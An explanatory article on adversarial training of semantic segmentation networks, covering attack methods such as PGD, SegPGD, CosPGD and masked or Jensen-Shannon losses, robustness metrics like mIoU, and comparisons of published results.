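# Adversarial training of semantic segmentation networks

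## What does it mean to train a segmentation network against attack, and how is success measured?

Adversarial training is a method for keeping a semantic segmentation network's labels correct when somebody has tampered with the image. The network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. Anyone with access to the network can compute changes to an image that are too faint for a person to notice but can make most of those labels wrong. The developers repeatedly compute such changes themselves during training and fit the network to the altered images.

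Adversarial training comes from image classification, where a network gives the whole picture a single label, and it has been the most successful defence there. Its record in segmentation is more mixed. Several segmentation networks that looked robust when they were published failed under stronger attacks by other researchers, so much of the subject concerns measuring robustness.

### The task, the networks and the images

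*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) lists automated driving, video surveillance and robotics among the uses of segmentation. In each, someone might gain by deceiving the system.

For an image of $w \times h$ pixels and $K$ classes, the network outputs $K$ scores for every pixel, and the class with the highest score becomes that pixel's label. The labels form the segmentation map. During training, a loss function measures how much the network's output differs from a reference map (the ground truth). The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one pixel is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right class. The loss for an image is the average over its pixels.

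Most segmentation networks have two parts. The backbone, or encoder, turns the image into a coarse grid of features that describe what is present. It usually starts as an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The decoder turns the grid into a full-resolution map. Metzen and colleagues describe how this works in FCN-8s, one of the first such networks. Its designers recast the final layers of a classifier called VGG16 as convolutions, so that it outputs a grid instead of one label. They then enlarged that grid in stages, combining it with finer features from earlier layers to recover the outlines of objects.

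Four later networks recur in the work on robustness. PSPNet pools the backbone's features over regions of several sizes, so that a pixel's label can depend on the whole scene. DeepLabv3 uses convolutions with gaps between the points they sample, which cover a wider area with the same amount of computation. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) and *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) use these two networks in their experiments. Gu and colleagues specify a ResNet-50 backbone, a convolutional classifier with 50 layers. UPerNet merges features from several depths of its backbone. Segmenter's backbone is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, and its decoder is a small transformer. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation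 Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) mainly uses UPerNet and Segmenter. Its UPerNet has a ConvNeXt backbone, a more recent convolutional design, and the "tiny" version has about 60 million parameters, compared with 26 million for its Segmenter.

Three datasets supply nearly all the results.

| Dataset | Classes | Validation images | Typical scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 20 object classes and background | 1,449 | A photograph with a few objects, such as a bird or a dog |
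| Cityscapes | 19 | 500 | A city street |
| ADE20K | 150 | 2,000 | Indoor and outdoor scenes with many kinds of object |

Researchers report robustness on the validation images. The original PASCAL VOC validation set has 1,449 images, the number Croce and colleagues give, but Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both give 1,499. PASCAL VOC comes with 1,464 training images. Most groups extend these to 10,582 with extra annotations, while Croce and colleagues trained on 8,498.

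### How an attack changes an image

An attack needs a limit, since an adversary free to repaint the picture could always win. The usual limit is the radius, written $\epsilon$: the largest change allowed to any colour value of any pixel. With $x$ for the image and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^{w \times h \times 3}.$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ (the l-infinity norm) means the largest absolute entry, and the second condition requires the result to still be an image. Digital images store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 levels. An attack can change any number of pixels and typically changes nearly all of them.

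A score is hard to interpret without the attack radius, which varies between papers. Xu and colleagues set the radius at 0.03, close to 8/255, because people might notice larger changes, and Gu and colleagues did the same. Croce and colleagues trained at 4/255, the usual figure for robust ImageNet classifiers, and tested their robust networks at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255.

The attacks in question are mostly white-box attacks, which can compute gradients through the network. Ordinary training asks how the loss would change if the weights changed, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attack holds the weights fixed, asks how the loss would change if the pixels changed, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

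$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the ground truth and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss. This step would raise the loss as much as possible if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Because it isn't linear, the gradient at the original image may poorly predict how the loss changes a full radius away.

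Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_{\epsilon}\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\right)\right).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the clipping moves any colour value outside the radius back to its edge. Gu and colleagues start the attack from a random point within the radius. Xu and colleagues use a variant called BIM, which starts from the original image and is otherwise the same. Both groups train with $\alpha = 0.01$ and three attack steps. Three steps of 0.01 can move a colour value from its original level to the edge of a 0.03 radius only if all three go in the same direction.

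These attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on a label map the adversary chooses, such as the same street without its pedestrians, so the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus. Researchers have also designed losses specifically for attacking segmentation, but the update rule stays much the same.

### Training on attacked images

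Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, write its aim as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack's problem: find the most damaging perturbation within the radius. The outer minimum is the developer's: find weights for which even that perturbation does little harm.

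In practice, training alternates between attacking images and updating the weights. The program draws a batch of training images, runs a few steps of PGD on them against the current network, computes the loss on the attacked images and updates the weights. It then draws the next batch and attacks again from scratch. Attacked images made in advance would not work, because each weight update changes which perturbations are effective.

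Training schemes differ in how much of each batch they attack. Xu and colleagues mix attacked and clean images in equal numbers (half-adversarial batches) to keep performance on clean images high, while Croce and colleagues attack every image (fully adversarial batches).

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to obtain the gradient, about the same work as an ordinary training update. With $k$ attack steps before each update, training therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as normal, as Croce and colleagues note, or four times as much for three steps and six times for five. If the program attacks only half of the images, the factor drops to roughly $k/2+1$. Gu and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for image classifiers. This is why developers train with so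 few attack steps. Three steps of PGD find a perturbation that raises the loss, but not the inner maximum in the formula above. The network learns to withstand perturbations about as effective as those it was trained on, and testing is needed to determine whether it also withstands more effective ones.

### Pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union

Two scores dominate the literature. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label:

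$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pixels labelled correctly}}{\text{number of pixels}}.$$

The other is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the pixels of that class that the network labels correctly, $FN_c$ the pixels of that class that it labels as something else, and $FP_c$ the pixels of other classes that it wrongly labels $c$. Then

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \text{IoU}_c.$$

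The fraction is the overlap between the region the network marks as $c$ and the region that really is $c$, divided by the total area the two regions cover. It falls when the network misses part of an object or marks pixels beyond the object's edge.

In the usual version, class-wise mIoU, each count runs over the whole test set before the division. (Image-wise mIoU, which divides within each image first, gives small objects more weight.)

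An invented example shows how the two scores can differ. The test set has 1,000 pixels and three classes. Rows give the true class, and columns give the network's label.

| | Labelled road | Labelled car | Labelled pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True road** | 780 | 20 | 0 | 800 |
| **True car** | 30 | 120 | 0 | 150 |
| **True pedestrian** | 25 | 5 | 20 | 50 |

The correct pixels lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is (780 + 120 + 20) / 1,000, or 92%. For road, the overlap is 780 and the union is 780 + 20 + 55 = 855, where the 55 are 30 car pixels and 25 pedestrian pixels mislabeled as road. The IoU is 780/855, or 91.2%. For car it is 120/175, or 68.6%, and for pedestrian 20/50, or 40%. The mean IoU is 66.6%.

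If an attack now causes the last 20 correctly labeled pedestrian pixels to be labeled as road, accuracy falls only two points, from 92% to 90%. Pedestrian IoU drops to zero and road IoU to 780/875, so mIoU falls fourteen points, from 66.6% to 52.6%.

The same gap appears in real data. Halmosi and colleagues found that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set. A program that labeled every pixel "background" would therefore reach 74% accuracy. Its class-wise mIoU would be only about 3.5%, because background would score 74%, the other twenty classes would score zero, and the mean is taken over all 21. So 74% accuracy under attack on this dataset may reflect real protection or almost none, and readers also need the mIoU to tell the difference.

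### Why a robust score is only an upper limit

Robust accuracy and robust mIoU are the same two scores, computed on attacked images. Ideally they would be measured under the worst perturbation within the radius, but there are too many perturbations to search exhaustively. An image of 473 by 473 pixels, the size at which Croce and colleagues tested on PASCAL VOC, has 671,187 colour values, and a radius of 8/255 allows each of them up to 17 levels. An attack instead follows gradients to one perturbation. If accuracy under that perturbation is 60%, accuracy under the worst one is at most 60% and may be lower by an unknown amount.

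Halmosi and colleagues therefore treat all such figures as upper bounds on robustness. A score near zero shows that the network is not robust, because the attack has produced images on which it fails, but a high score may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was weak. Running the same attack for longer can lower the bound, though a score that stops falling may only show that the attack has got stuck. Trying several different attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image (an ensemble attack) lowers the bound further. Attacks cannot establish a lower bound, which requires a mathematical proof about the network.

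The caveat also applies to comparisons. If one network scores ten points above another under a single attack, the second may be weaker only against that attack. Halmosi and colleagues found that the most effective attack differed from network to network.

### What happens to background pixels

Papers also differ in which pixels they include. In PASCAL VOC, "background" covers everything outside the twenty object classes, and researchers who train robust networks generally treat it as a separate class. Cityscapes labels pixels outside its 19 classes "void", and Xu et al., Gu et al. and Halmosi et al. all left those pixels out of training. Halmosi et al. call it slightly inconsistent to include background but leave out void pixels, but they did so to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. On ADE20K, the standard practice in non-robust training is to ignore the background and predict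 150 classes.

Croce and colleagues train with the background as an additional class, which makes 21 classes on PASCAL VOC and 151 on ADE20K. They object to leaving it out because an adversary has no reason to perturb only pixels that belong to a named class, and a deployed network has to label every pixel.

To check whether the extra background class does any harm, they trained a UPerNet on clean ADE20K images with and without it and scored both versions on only the 150 named classes. The version trained on 150 classes reached 80.4% accuracy and 43.8% mIoU, and the version trained on 151 reached 80.2% and 43.8%. An adversarially trained pair was similarly close, at 76.6% and 37.8% against 76.4% and 37.5%. The extra class therefore made little difference to performance on the named classes. Including background pixels in the score had a larger effect, lowering the same clean 151-class network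 from 80.2% to 75.5% accuracy and from 43.8% to 41.1% mIoU.

Papers also differ in how they prepare the images. According to Halmosi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues attack a central crop of each PASCAL VOC image, whereas Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues attack overlapping tiles and average the predictions where the tiles overlap, which improves the segmentation map. Halmosi and colleagues attack the whole image. These choices alone may cause differences of a few points between papers.

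### From the first attacks to the first defences

The first attacks on segmentation date from 2017. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) assigned every pixel a wrong target class, then followed gradients until every pixel was misclassified or 200 steps had passed. They tested early segmentation networks on 736 PASCAL VOC images. The attack lowered mIoU from 65.49% to 4.09% for a network with a VGG backbone, and from 48.04% to 3.98% for one with the older AlexNet backbone.

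As a control, they shuffled the values of each perturbation at random. The VGG network scored 65.47% on images with the shuffled perturbations, almost the same as on clean images. Shuffling does not change the strength of the noise, so the damage came from its exact pattern. Their method did not limit each image's perturbation to a fixed radius, so these figures are not directly comparable with later ones.

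Metzen and colleagues, working on Cityscapes in the same year, set a harder goal of finding a single perturbation that would work on any image. They found two kinds. One made the network output nearly the same segmentation map of a street scene for any input image. The other removed the pedestrians and left the rest of the map mostly unchanged. To build the second, they took the network's own map for each training image and replaced each pedestrian pixel's label with the nearest other label. They then searched for one noise pattern that pushed the network's outputs on all the training images towards these edited maps. The patterns also worked on validation images not used in the search.

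In 2018, Arnab, Miksik and Torr broadly tested existing segmentation networks with FGSM and related attacks. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports their observation that many findings about classification do not carry over directly to segmentation. Gu and colleagues report another of their findings, that perturbations computed at one image scale often fail at another. This suggested that ordinary segmentation networks had some natural protection against attackers without access to their gradients, until later work produced perturbations that transferred better.

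Defences came more slowly than attacks. Metzen and colleagues mention an early use of adversarial examples in training a network to outline masses in mammograms, but the aim was to reduce overfitting. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) lists shared adversarial training, which protects segmentation networks against a single perturbation applied to every image. Xu and colleagues then presented their 2020 work as the first comprehensive study of adversarial training for segmentation, and Halmosi and colleagues agree that nobody had treated the problem in depth before.

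## Why is it harder to fool every pixel than one image label?

An attack on an image classifier only has to make one label wrong, while an attack on a segmentation network has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more with a single perturbation. A change that pushes one pixel towards a wrong class may push its neighbour back towards the right one. PGD with cross-entropy, the standard attack on classifiers, makes slow progress here, and its weak results led some early researchers to believe that segmentation networks were naturally robust. Since 2017, researchers have proposed other losses, which differ mainly in how much influence they give to pixels that are already misclassified.

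### One perturbation and two million conditions

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, write the adversary's problem as a search for the smallest perturbation that mislabels every pixel:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i} \neq y_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,d,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $x+\delta$ must still be an image. For a classifier, $d$ is 1. For a full Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, it is more than 2 million. Many attacks on classifiers cannot handle this, because they work by tuning one weight that balances the size of the perturbation against a single condition. Each step is also expensive. For one large network, computing the gradient for a full Cityscapes image took about 22 GiB of memory.

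With so many conditions to meet, Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful once 99% of the pixels are wrong. Their attack gradually drops up to 1% of the conditions, choosing those furthest from being met. Otherwise the penalties on a few hard-to-fool pixels would keep growing and inflate the whole perturbation. On Cityscapes, the attack needed an average perturbation of less than 1/255 for every network they tested. It did much worse against a robust UPerNet that Croce and colleagues had trained on PASCAL VOC. At a radius of 32/255, it failed to reach the 99% mark on 77% of 160 images, while Croce and colleagues' attack reached it on all of them.

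Most other researchers fix the radius and try to mislabel as many pixels as possible within it. A count of wrong pixels gives no useful gradient because it stays constant until a label flips. The attack therefore maximises a loss summed over the pixels, and works well only if raising that sum also flips more labels.

### Which pixels dominate the cross-entropy gradient

The network's class scores for a pixel, $u_k$, are its logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{u_k}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD uses is a sum over pixels $a$ and classes $k$:

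$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a, y_a) = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\,\nabla_x u_{ak}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial u_{ak}$ depends on the choice of loss, and its size determines how strongly pixel $a$ pulls on the shared perturbation. For cross-entropy it equals $p_k - 1$ for the right class and $p_k$ for every other class. With $p_y$ for the probability of the right class, Croce and colleagues derive these bounds on the pull of one pixel:

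$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

The right class contributes $(1-p_y)^2$. The other classes share the remaining probability, $1-p_y$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they share it equally, which gives the lower bound, and cannot exceed $1-p_y$, which gives the upper bound. A tighter upper bound is $2(1-p_y)^2$, because the squares of non-negative numbers that sum to $s$ sum to at most $s^2$. The pull is therefore roughly proportional to $1-p_y$. It is close to zero for a pixel the network labels correctly with high confidence and largest for a pixel that is completely wrong.

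An attack that maximizes cross-entropy keeps increasing the loss on predictions that are already wrong. This does no harm against a classifier, because the attack has finished once the label is wrong. In segmentation, the wrong pixels continue to influence the perturbation when it should be changing the remaining correct ones. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the total loss can keep rising without a single new error. The gradient of each pixel's loss with respect to its logits never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ in norm, but it doesn't decline after the label flips.

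The bounds cover only the first factor of the gradient. The second, $\nabla_x u_{ak}$, describes how the logits respond to the image and varies from pixel to pixel, so a large first factor does not guarantee a large effect. However, Gu and colleagues tracked the loss during attacks on an adversarially trained PSPNet and found that misclassified pixels accounted for most of it, which is consistent with the bounds.

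*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) shows an example of this on a PASCAL VOC image. After 40 attack steps, PGD had caused the network to give most of the image one label, but that class was present in the image, so the region containing it was still labelled correctly.

### Giving wrong pixels less weight

The attack of Xie and colleagues, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG, ignores wrong pixels completely. A random permutation of the classes, drawn once per image, turns each pixel's true class $l_n$ into its target class $l'_n$. At step $m$ it collects the set $T_m$ of pixels that are still correct and computes

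$$r_m = \sum_{n \in T_m} \left[\nabla_x f_{l'_n}(x_m) - \nabla_x f_{l_n}(x_m)\right].$$

Here $f$ stands for the logits. DAG rescales $r_m$ so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, adds it to the image and repeats. Because the formula uses differences between logits, every pixel in $T_m$ contributes a gradient of the same size at the logits, however confident the network is about that pixel.

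SegPGD, by Gu and colleagues, keeps both groups of pixels but weights them differently. With $L_i$ for the cross-entropy of pixel $i$ and $d$ again for the number of pixels, its loss is

$$L_{\text{SegPGD}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1-\lambda(t) & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is correct,} \\ \lambda(t) & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases} \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

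at step $t$ of $T$. Only correct pixels count in the first step. The weight of the wrong ones then rises in a straight line towards one half, where the loss would be ordinary cross-entropy again. The group also tried a logarithmic and an exponential schedule, with similar results, and constant weights such as 0.1 or 0.3, which did less well. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness in segmentation and object detection, describes SegPGD as weighting wrong pixels more heavily than correct ones near the end. That is a mistake, since $\lambda$ never reaches one half.

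Agnihotri and colleagues object to sorting pixels into just two groups. The sorting ignores how confident the network is, and a pixel's weight jumps whenever its label flips, so the direction of the attack can fluctuate from step to step. The rising $\lambda$ also gradually cancels the method's own effect. In CosPGD, they instead multiply the loss of each pixel by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, written as a vector $e_y$ with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere:

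$$L_{\text{CosPGD}} = \sum_i \cos\!\left(\text{softmax}(u_i),\, e_{y_i}\right) L_i, \qquad \cos(p, e_y) = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}.$$

CosPGD gives a pixel a weight near 1 if the network gets it right with confidence and near 0 if the network gets it badly wrong. A small change in the network's output provably causes only a small change in the weight. Over 100 attack steps on DeepLabv3, the gradient direction changed less often with CosPGD than with PGD or SegPGD. On PASCAL VOC, 100 steps of PGD lowered the mIoU of this normally trained network to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero.

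Anyone who implements CosPGD has to decide whether to treat the weight as a constant in each step. The printed formula has the weight inside the gradient. With two classes, the product of weight and cross-entropy is largest at a true-class probability just above 0.4. Following the formula literally would therefore pull confidently wrong pixels back towards the class boundary, though not across it. Treating the weight as a constant avoids this.

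### Masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Croce and colleagues propose two further losses. Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy for correct pixels and zero for wrong ones:

$$L_{\text{MCE}}(u, y) = \mathbb{I}\!\left(\arg\max_j u_j = y\right) \cdot L_{\text{CE}}(u, y),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The idea resembles DAG's, although masked cross-entropy has no target classes and does depend on confidence. Metzen and colleagues had also used a mask in 2017, in their targeted attacks, to leave out pixels that the network already assigned to the target class with enough confidence.

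The other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing each with their average. Here the two distributions are the network's prediction $p$ and the right answer $e_y$:

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(e_y \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Unlike cross-entropy, $L_{\text{JS}}$ has a maximum, $\log 2$. Its derivative with respect to the logits is

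$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{JS}}}{\partial u_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y \log\!\left(\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}\right)(\delta_{yk} - p_k),$$

where $\delta_{yk}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. As $p_y$ approaches zero, $p_y \log p_y$ does too, so the pull of a confidently wrong pixel vanishes without any mask or schedule.

### A worked example with two classes

In this example, a two-class network segments a three-pixel image. It classifies one pixel correctly, with a true-class probability of 0.9, and the other two incorrectly, with true-class probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001. The table gives the size of each pixel's derivative with respect to the true-class logit, treating CosPGD's weight as a constant. Because there are only two classes, the derivative for the other logit has the same size.

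| Loss | Correct pixel (0.9) | Wrong pixel (0.05) | Wrong pixel (0.001) | 0.05 pixel relative to correct | 0.001 pixel relative to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| SegPGD, step 1 of 10 ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, step 6 of 10 ($\lambda = 0.25$) | 0.075 | 0.238 | 0.250 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| SegPGD, step 10 of 10 ($\lambda = 0.45$) | 0.055 | 0.428 | 0.450 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
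| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.072 | 0.003 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because PGD uses the sign of the gradient and multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes nothing.

Under cross-entropy, a wrong pixel whose true class has a predicted probability of 0.05 contributes about ten times as much to the gradient as each correct pixel. If these contributions simply add up, such wrong pixels match all the correct ones combined once they make up about a tenth of the image. Under SegPGD, they must make up about a quarter of the image at step 6, but only about 11% at step 10. SegPGD is therefore close to plain cross-entropy by the end, as Agnihotri and colleagues point out.

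In the Jensen-Shannon row, the gradient comes close to vanishing only for pixels with a very low true-class probability. The pixel at 0.001 has a tenth of the correct pixel's pull, but the one at 0.05 has about twice the correct pixel's pull. The pull peaks at a true-class probability of about 0.32, which with two classes means a pixel that is only just wrong. A wrong pixel has less pull than the correct one only when its probability falls below about 0.017. Much of this loss's gradient therefore pushes recently flipped pixels further from the boundary.

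### Why ignored pixels revert

Pushing misclassified pixels further past the decision boundary can be useful. All pixels share one perturbation, and each step changes nearly every colour value in the image. If misclassified pixels have no weight, the next step is optimized only for its effect on the correctly classified pixels. That step may raise the true-class probability of recently flipped pixels, making those just past the boundary correct again. These pixels regain their weight in the following step and may flip back, so the attack can oscillate.

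Gu and colleagues give this as their reason for not leaving $\lambda$ at zero. On two adversarially trained PASCAL VOC networks, they found that with the same amount of computation, SegPGD lowered mIoU further than a version of PGD that counted only correctly classified pixels.

Croce and colleagues also warn about oscillation, yet their masked loss often beats SegPGD. On their robust PASCAL VOC UPerNet at a radius of 12/255, the masked loss lowered accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 45.3% for SegPGD. The two groups used different step sizes, which may explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues moved each colour value by 0.01 per step within a radius of 0.03, enough to disturb many pixels near the boundary. Croce and colleagues optimised their own losses with APGD, a variant of PGD that reduces its step size when progress stalls. They applied the mask only when computing the gradient, because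 APGD's step size depends on the loss value, and a masked loss can drop when an attack succeeds.

They suggest that the best loss depends on the radius. At a large radius, the attack can push wrong pixels so far past the boundary that they rarely revert, so masking them concentrates the effort on the rest. At a small radius, many pixels stay near the boundary, so it helps to keep pushing on all of them. Their results for the robust UPerNet fit this explanation. At 4/255, Jensen-Shannon was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.7%, compared with 89.2% for the masked loss. At 12/255, the masked loss was clearly stronger, reducing accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon. The results for a normally trained UPerNet fit less well. The masked loss was already stronger at 0.25/255, with an accuracy of 71.2% compared with 72.4%, even though most pixels were still correct under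 either attack.

### SegPGD's convergence analysis

Gu and colleagues present a "convergence analysis" to explain why SegPGD flips more pixels than PGD in the same number of steps. They argue that pixels the network already gets wrong on the clean image will mostly stay wrong, because natural errors are not very sensitive to small noise. In the first step, when $\lambda$ is zero, SegPGD can therefore ignore these pixels and use only the correct ones, while PGD's step is a compromise between the two groups. For later steps, they only restate that SegPGD gives correct pixels more weight, and then present curves from attacks on trained networks.

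This argument does not prove convergence, because it gives no rate, limit or bound on the number of wrong pixels after $T$ steps. Even for the first step, it shows only that SegPGD's direction is better at raising the summed loss of the correct pixels, provided that the loss is nearly linear over the step. A higher summed loss need not mean more misclassified pixels, as Gu and colleagues stress when they criticise cross-entropy. The assumption that wrong pixels stay wrong also covers only natural errors. Gu and colleagues reject it for errors caused by the attack, so they raise $\lambda$ later on.

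The paper also contains two slips. The analysis defines $g$ as the negative of the loss, so the attack should lower $g$. The general update does this with a minus sign, but the simplified first step has a plus sign, which would improve the network's predictions. The text also gives $\lambda = 1$ for SegFGSM, the single-step version, but the formula gives $\lambda = 0$ when $t = 1$ and $T = 1$. Only zero agrees with the paper's statement that SegFGSM considers only correctly classified pixels. An attack built with $\lambda = 1$ would target only pixels that are already wrong.

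The experiments better support the first-step claim. Gu and colleagues compared FGSM with SegFGSM on eight networks, and SegFGSM lowered mIoU further on every one, by about 5 to 6 points on the four normally trained networks and 1 to 3 points on the four adversarially trained ones. For example, on a normally trained PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, FGSM reduced mIoU to 36.76% and SegFGSM reduced it to 30.80%.

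### Attacking mIoU instead of accuracy

The losses so far treat every pixel as equally valuable, which suits an attack on pixel accuracy. Class-wise mIoU is harder to attack, because it pools the counts from all test images before dividing. The effect of changing one image thus depends on what happens to all the others. Croce and colleagues get round this with an upper bound. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator of the IoU can only make the fraction larger, so for each class $c$

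$$\text{IoU}_c \;\le\; \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FN_c} = \frac{TP_c}{N_c},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of pixels that truly belong to the class. The last fraction is the accuracy on that class. Averaging over classes, and writing $TP_{c,i}$ for the correct pixels of class $c$ in image $i$, gives

$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{TP_c}{N_c} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{TP_{c,i}}{N_c}.$$

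The right-hand side, class-balanced accuracy, is a sum over images, so an attack can lower it one image at a time. Each correct pixel counts in proportion to $1/N_c$. Putting that weight into the masked loss gives the balanced masked cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{MCE-Bal}}(u, y) = \frac{1}{N_y}\, \mathbb{I}\!\left(\arg\max_j u_j = y\right) \cdot L_{\text{CE}}(u, y).$$

To avoid using information from the test set, they take $N_y$ from the training images.

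In the invented test set of 800 road, 150 car and 50 pedestrian pixels, the class accuracies were 97.5%, 80% and 40%. Their average, 72.5%, is the upper bound on the mIoU, which was 66.6%. A pedestrian pixel has 16 times the weight of a road pixel in this average, so flipping the 20 correct pedestrian pixels lowers the bound by 13.3 points, while flipping 20 correct road pixels lowers it by only 0.8.

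The bound does not depend on which wrong label a pixel receives. If those 20 road pixels are labeled "pedestrian", the new false positives cut pedestrian IoU from 40% to 28.6%, and mIoU falls by 4.6 points, more than five times as much as the bound does. An attack that steered its errors into rare classes might therefore do more damage than one using this loss. If an attack drives the bound to zero, however, mIoU must also be zero.

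In tests by Croce and colleagues, the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of five single attacks in 15 of 18 combinations of network and radius, but it was usually less effective at lowering accuracy. On the robust PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 12/255, it lowered mIoU to 6.7% and accuracy to 36.9%, while the unbalanced version lowered them to 10.3% and 31.5%. At 4/255, the balanced loss was the weakest of the five on both scores. One loss is therefore unlikely to give both the lowest accuracy and the lowest mIoU at every radius, which is a reason to combine several in an ensemble.

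### Attack losses of 2025 and 2026

The most recent change to the loss comes from Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*. They replace cross-entropy with a family of losses controlled by a number $q$:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For other values, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,1-q}$, so a lower $q$ gives confidently correct pixels more influence. If the gradient norm is replaced with its lower bound, a pixel's influence peaks at $p_y = (1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.75 for $q = -2$ and 0.5 for $q = 0$.

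Their attack raises $q$ linearly from −2 to 1 as it runs. They chose this schedule from six candidates using separate validation images and used it unchanged for every network. The idea is close to SegPGD's, but it weights pixels smoothly instead of dividing them into two groups. In the worked example, the wrong pixel at 0.05 would have about 1/600 of the correct pixel's pull at the start and 9.5 times the correct pixel's pull at the end.

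They also tested constant values of $q$, and some of the results support Croce and colleagues' explanation of why the best loss depends on the radius. On the robust PASCAL VOC and ADE20K networks, the value that lowered accuracy most was 0.5 at a radius of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255, so attacks at larger radii worked better with less weight on misclassified pixels. An adversarially trained Cityscapes network did not show this trend.

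Matyasko and colleagues also corrected an imbalance in earlier results. Croce and colleagues had run SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD and a fixed step size, but ran their own losses with APGD and a radius that started at twice the limit and then shrank. Matyasko and colleagues ran every loss with this stronger optimiser for the same 300 steps. The table shows pixel accuracy on the robust PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 12/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

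| Loss | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | not tested | 53.1% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |
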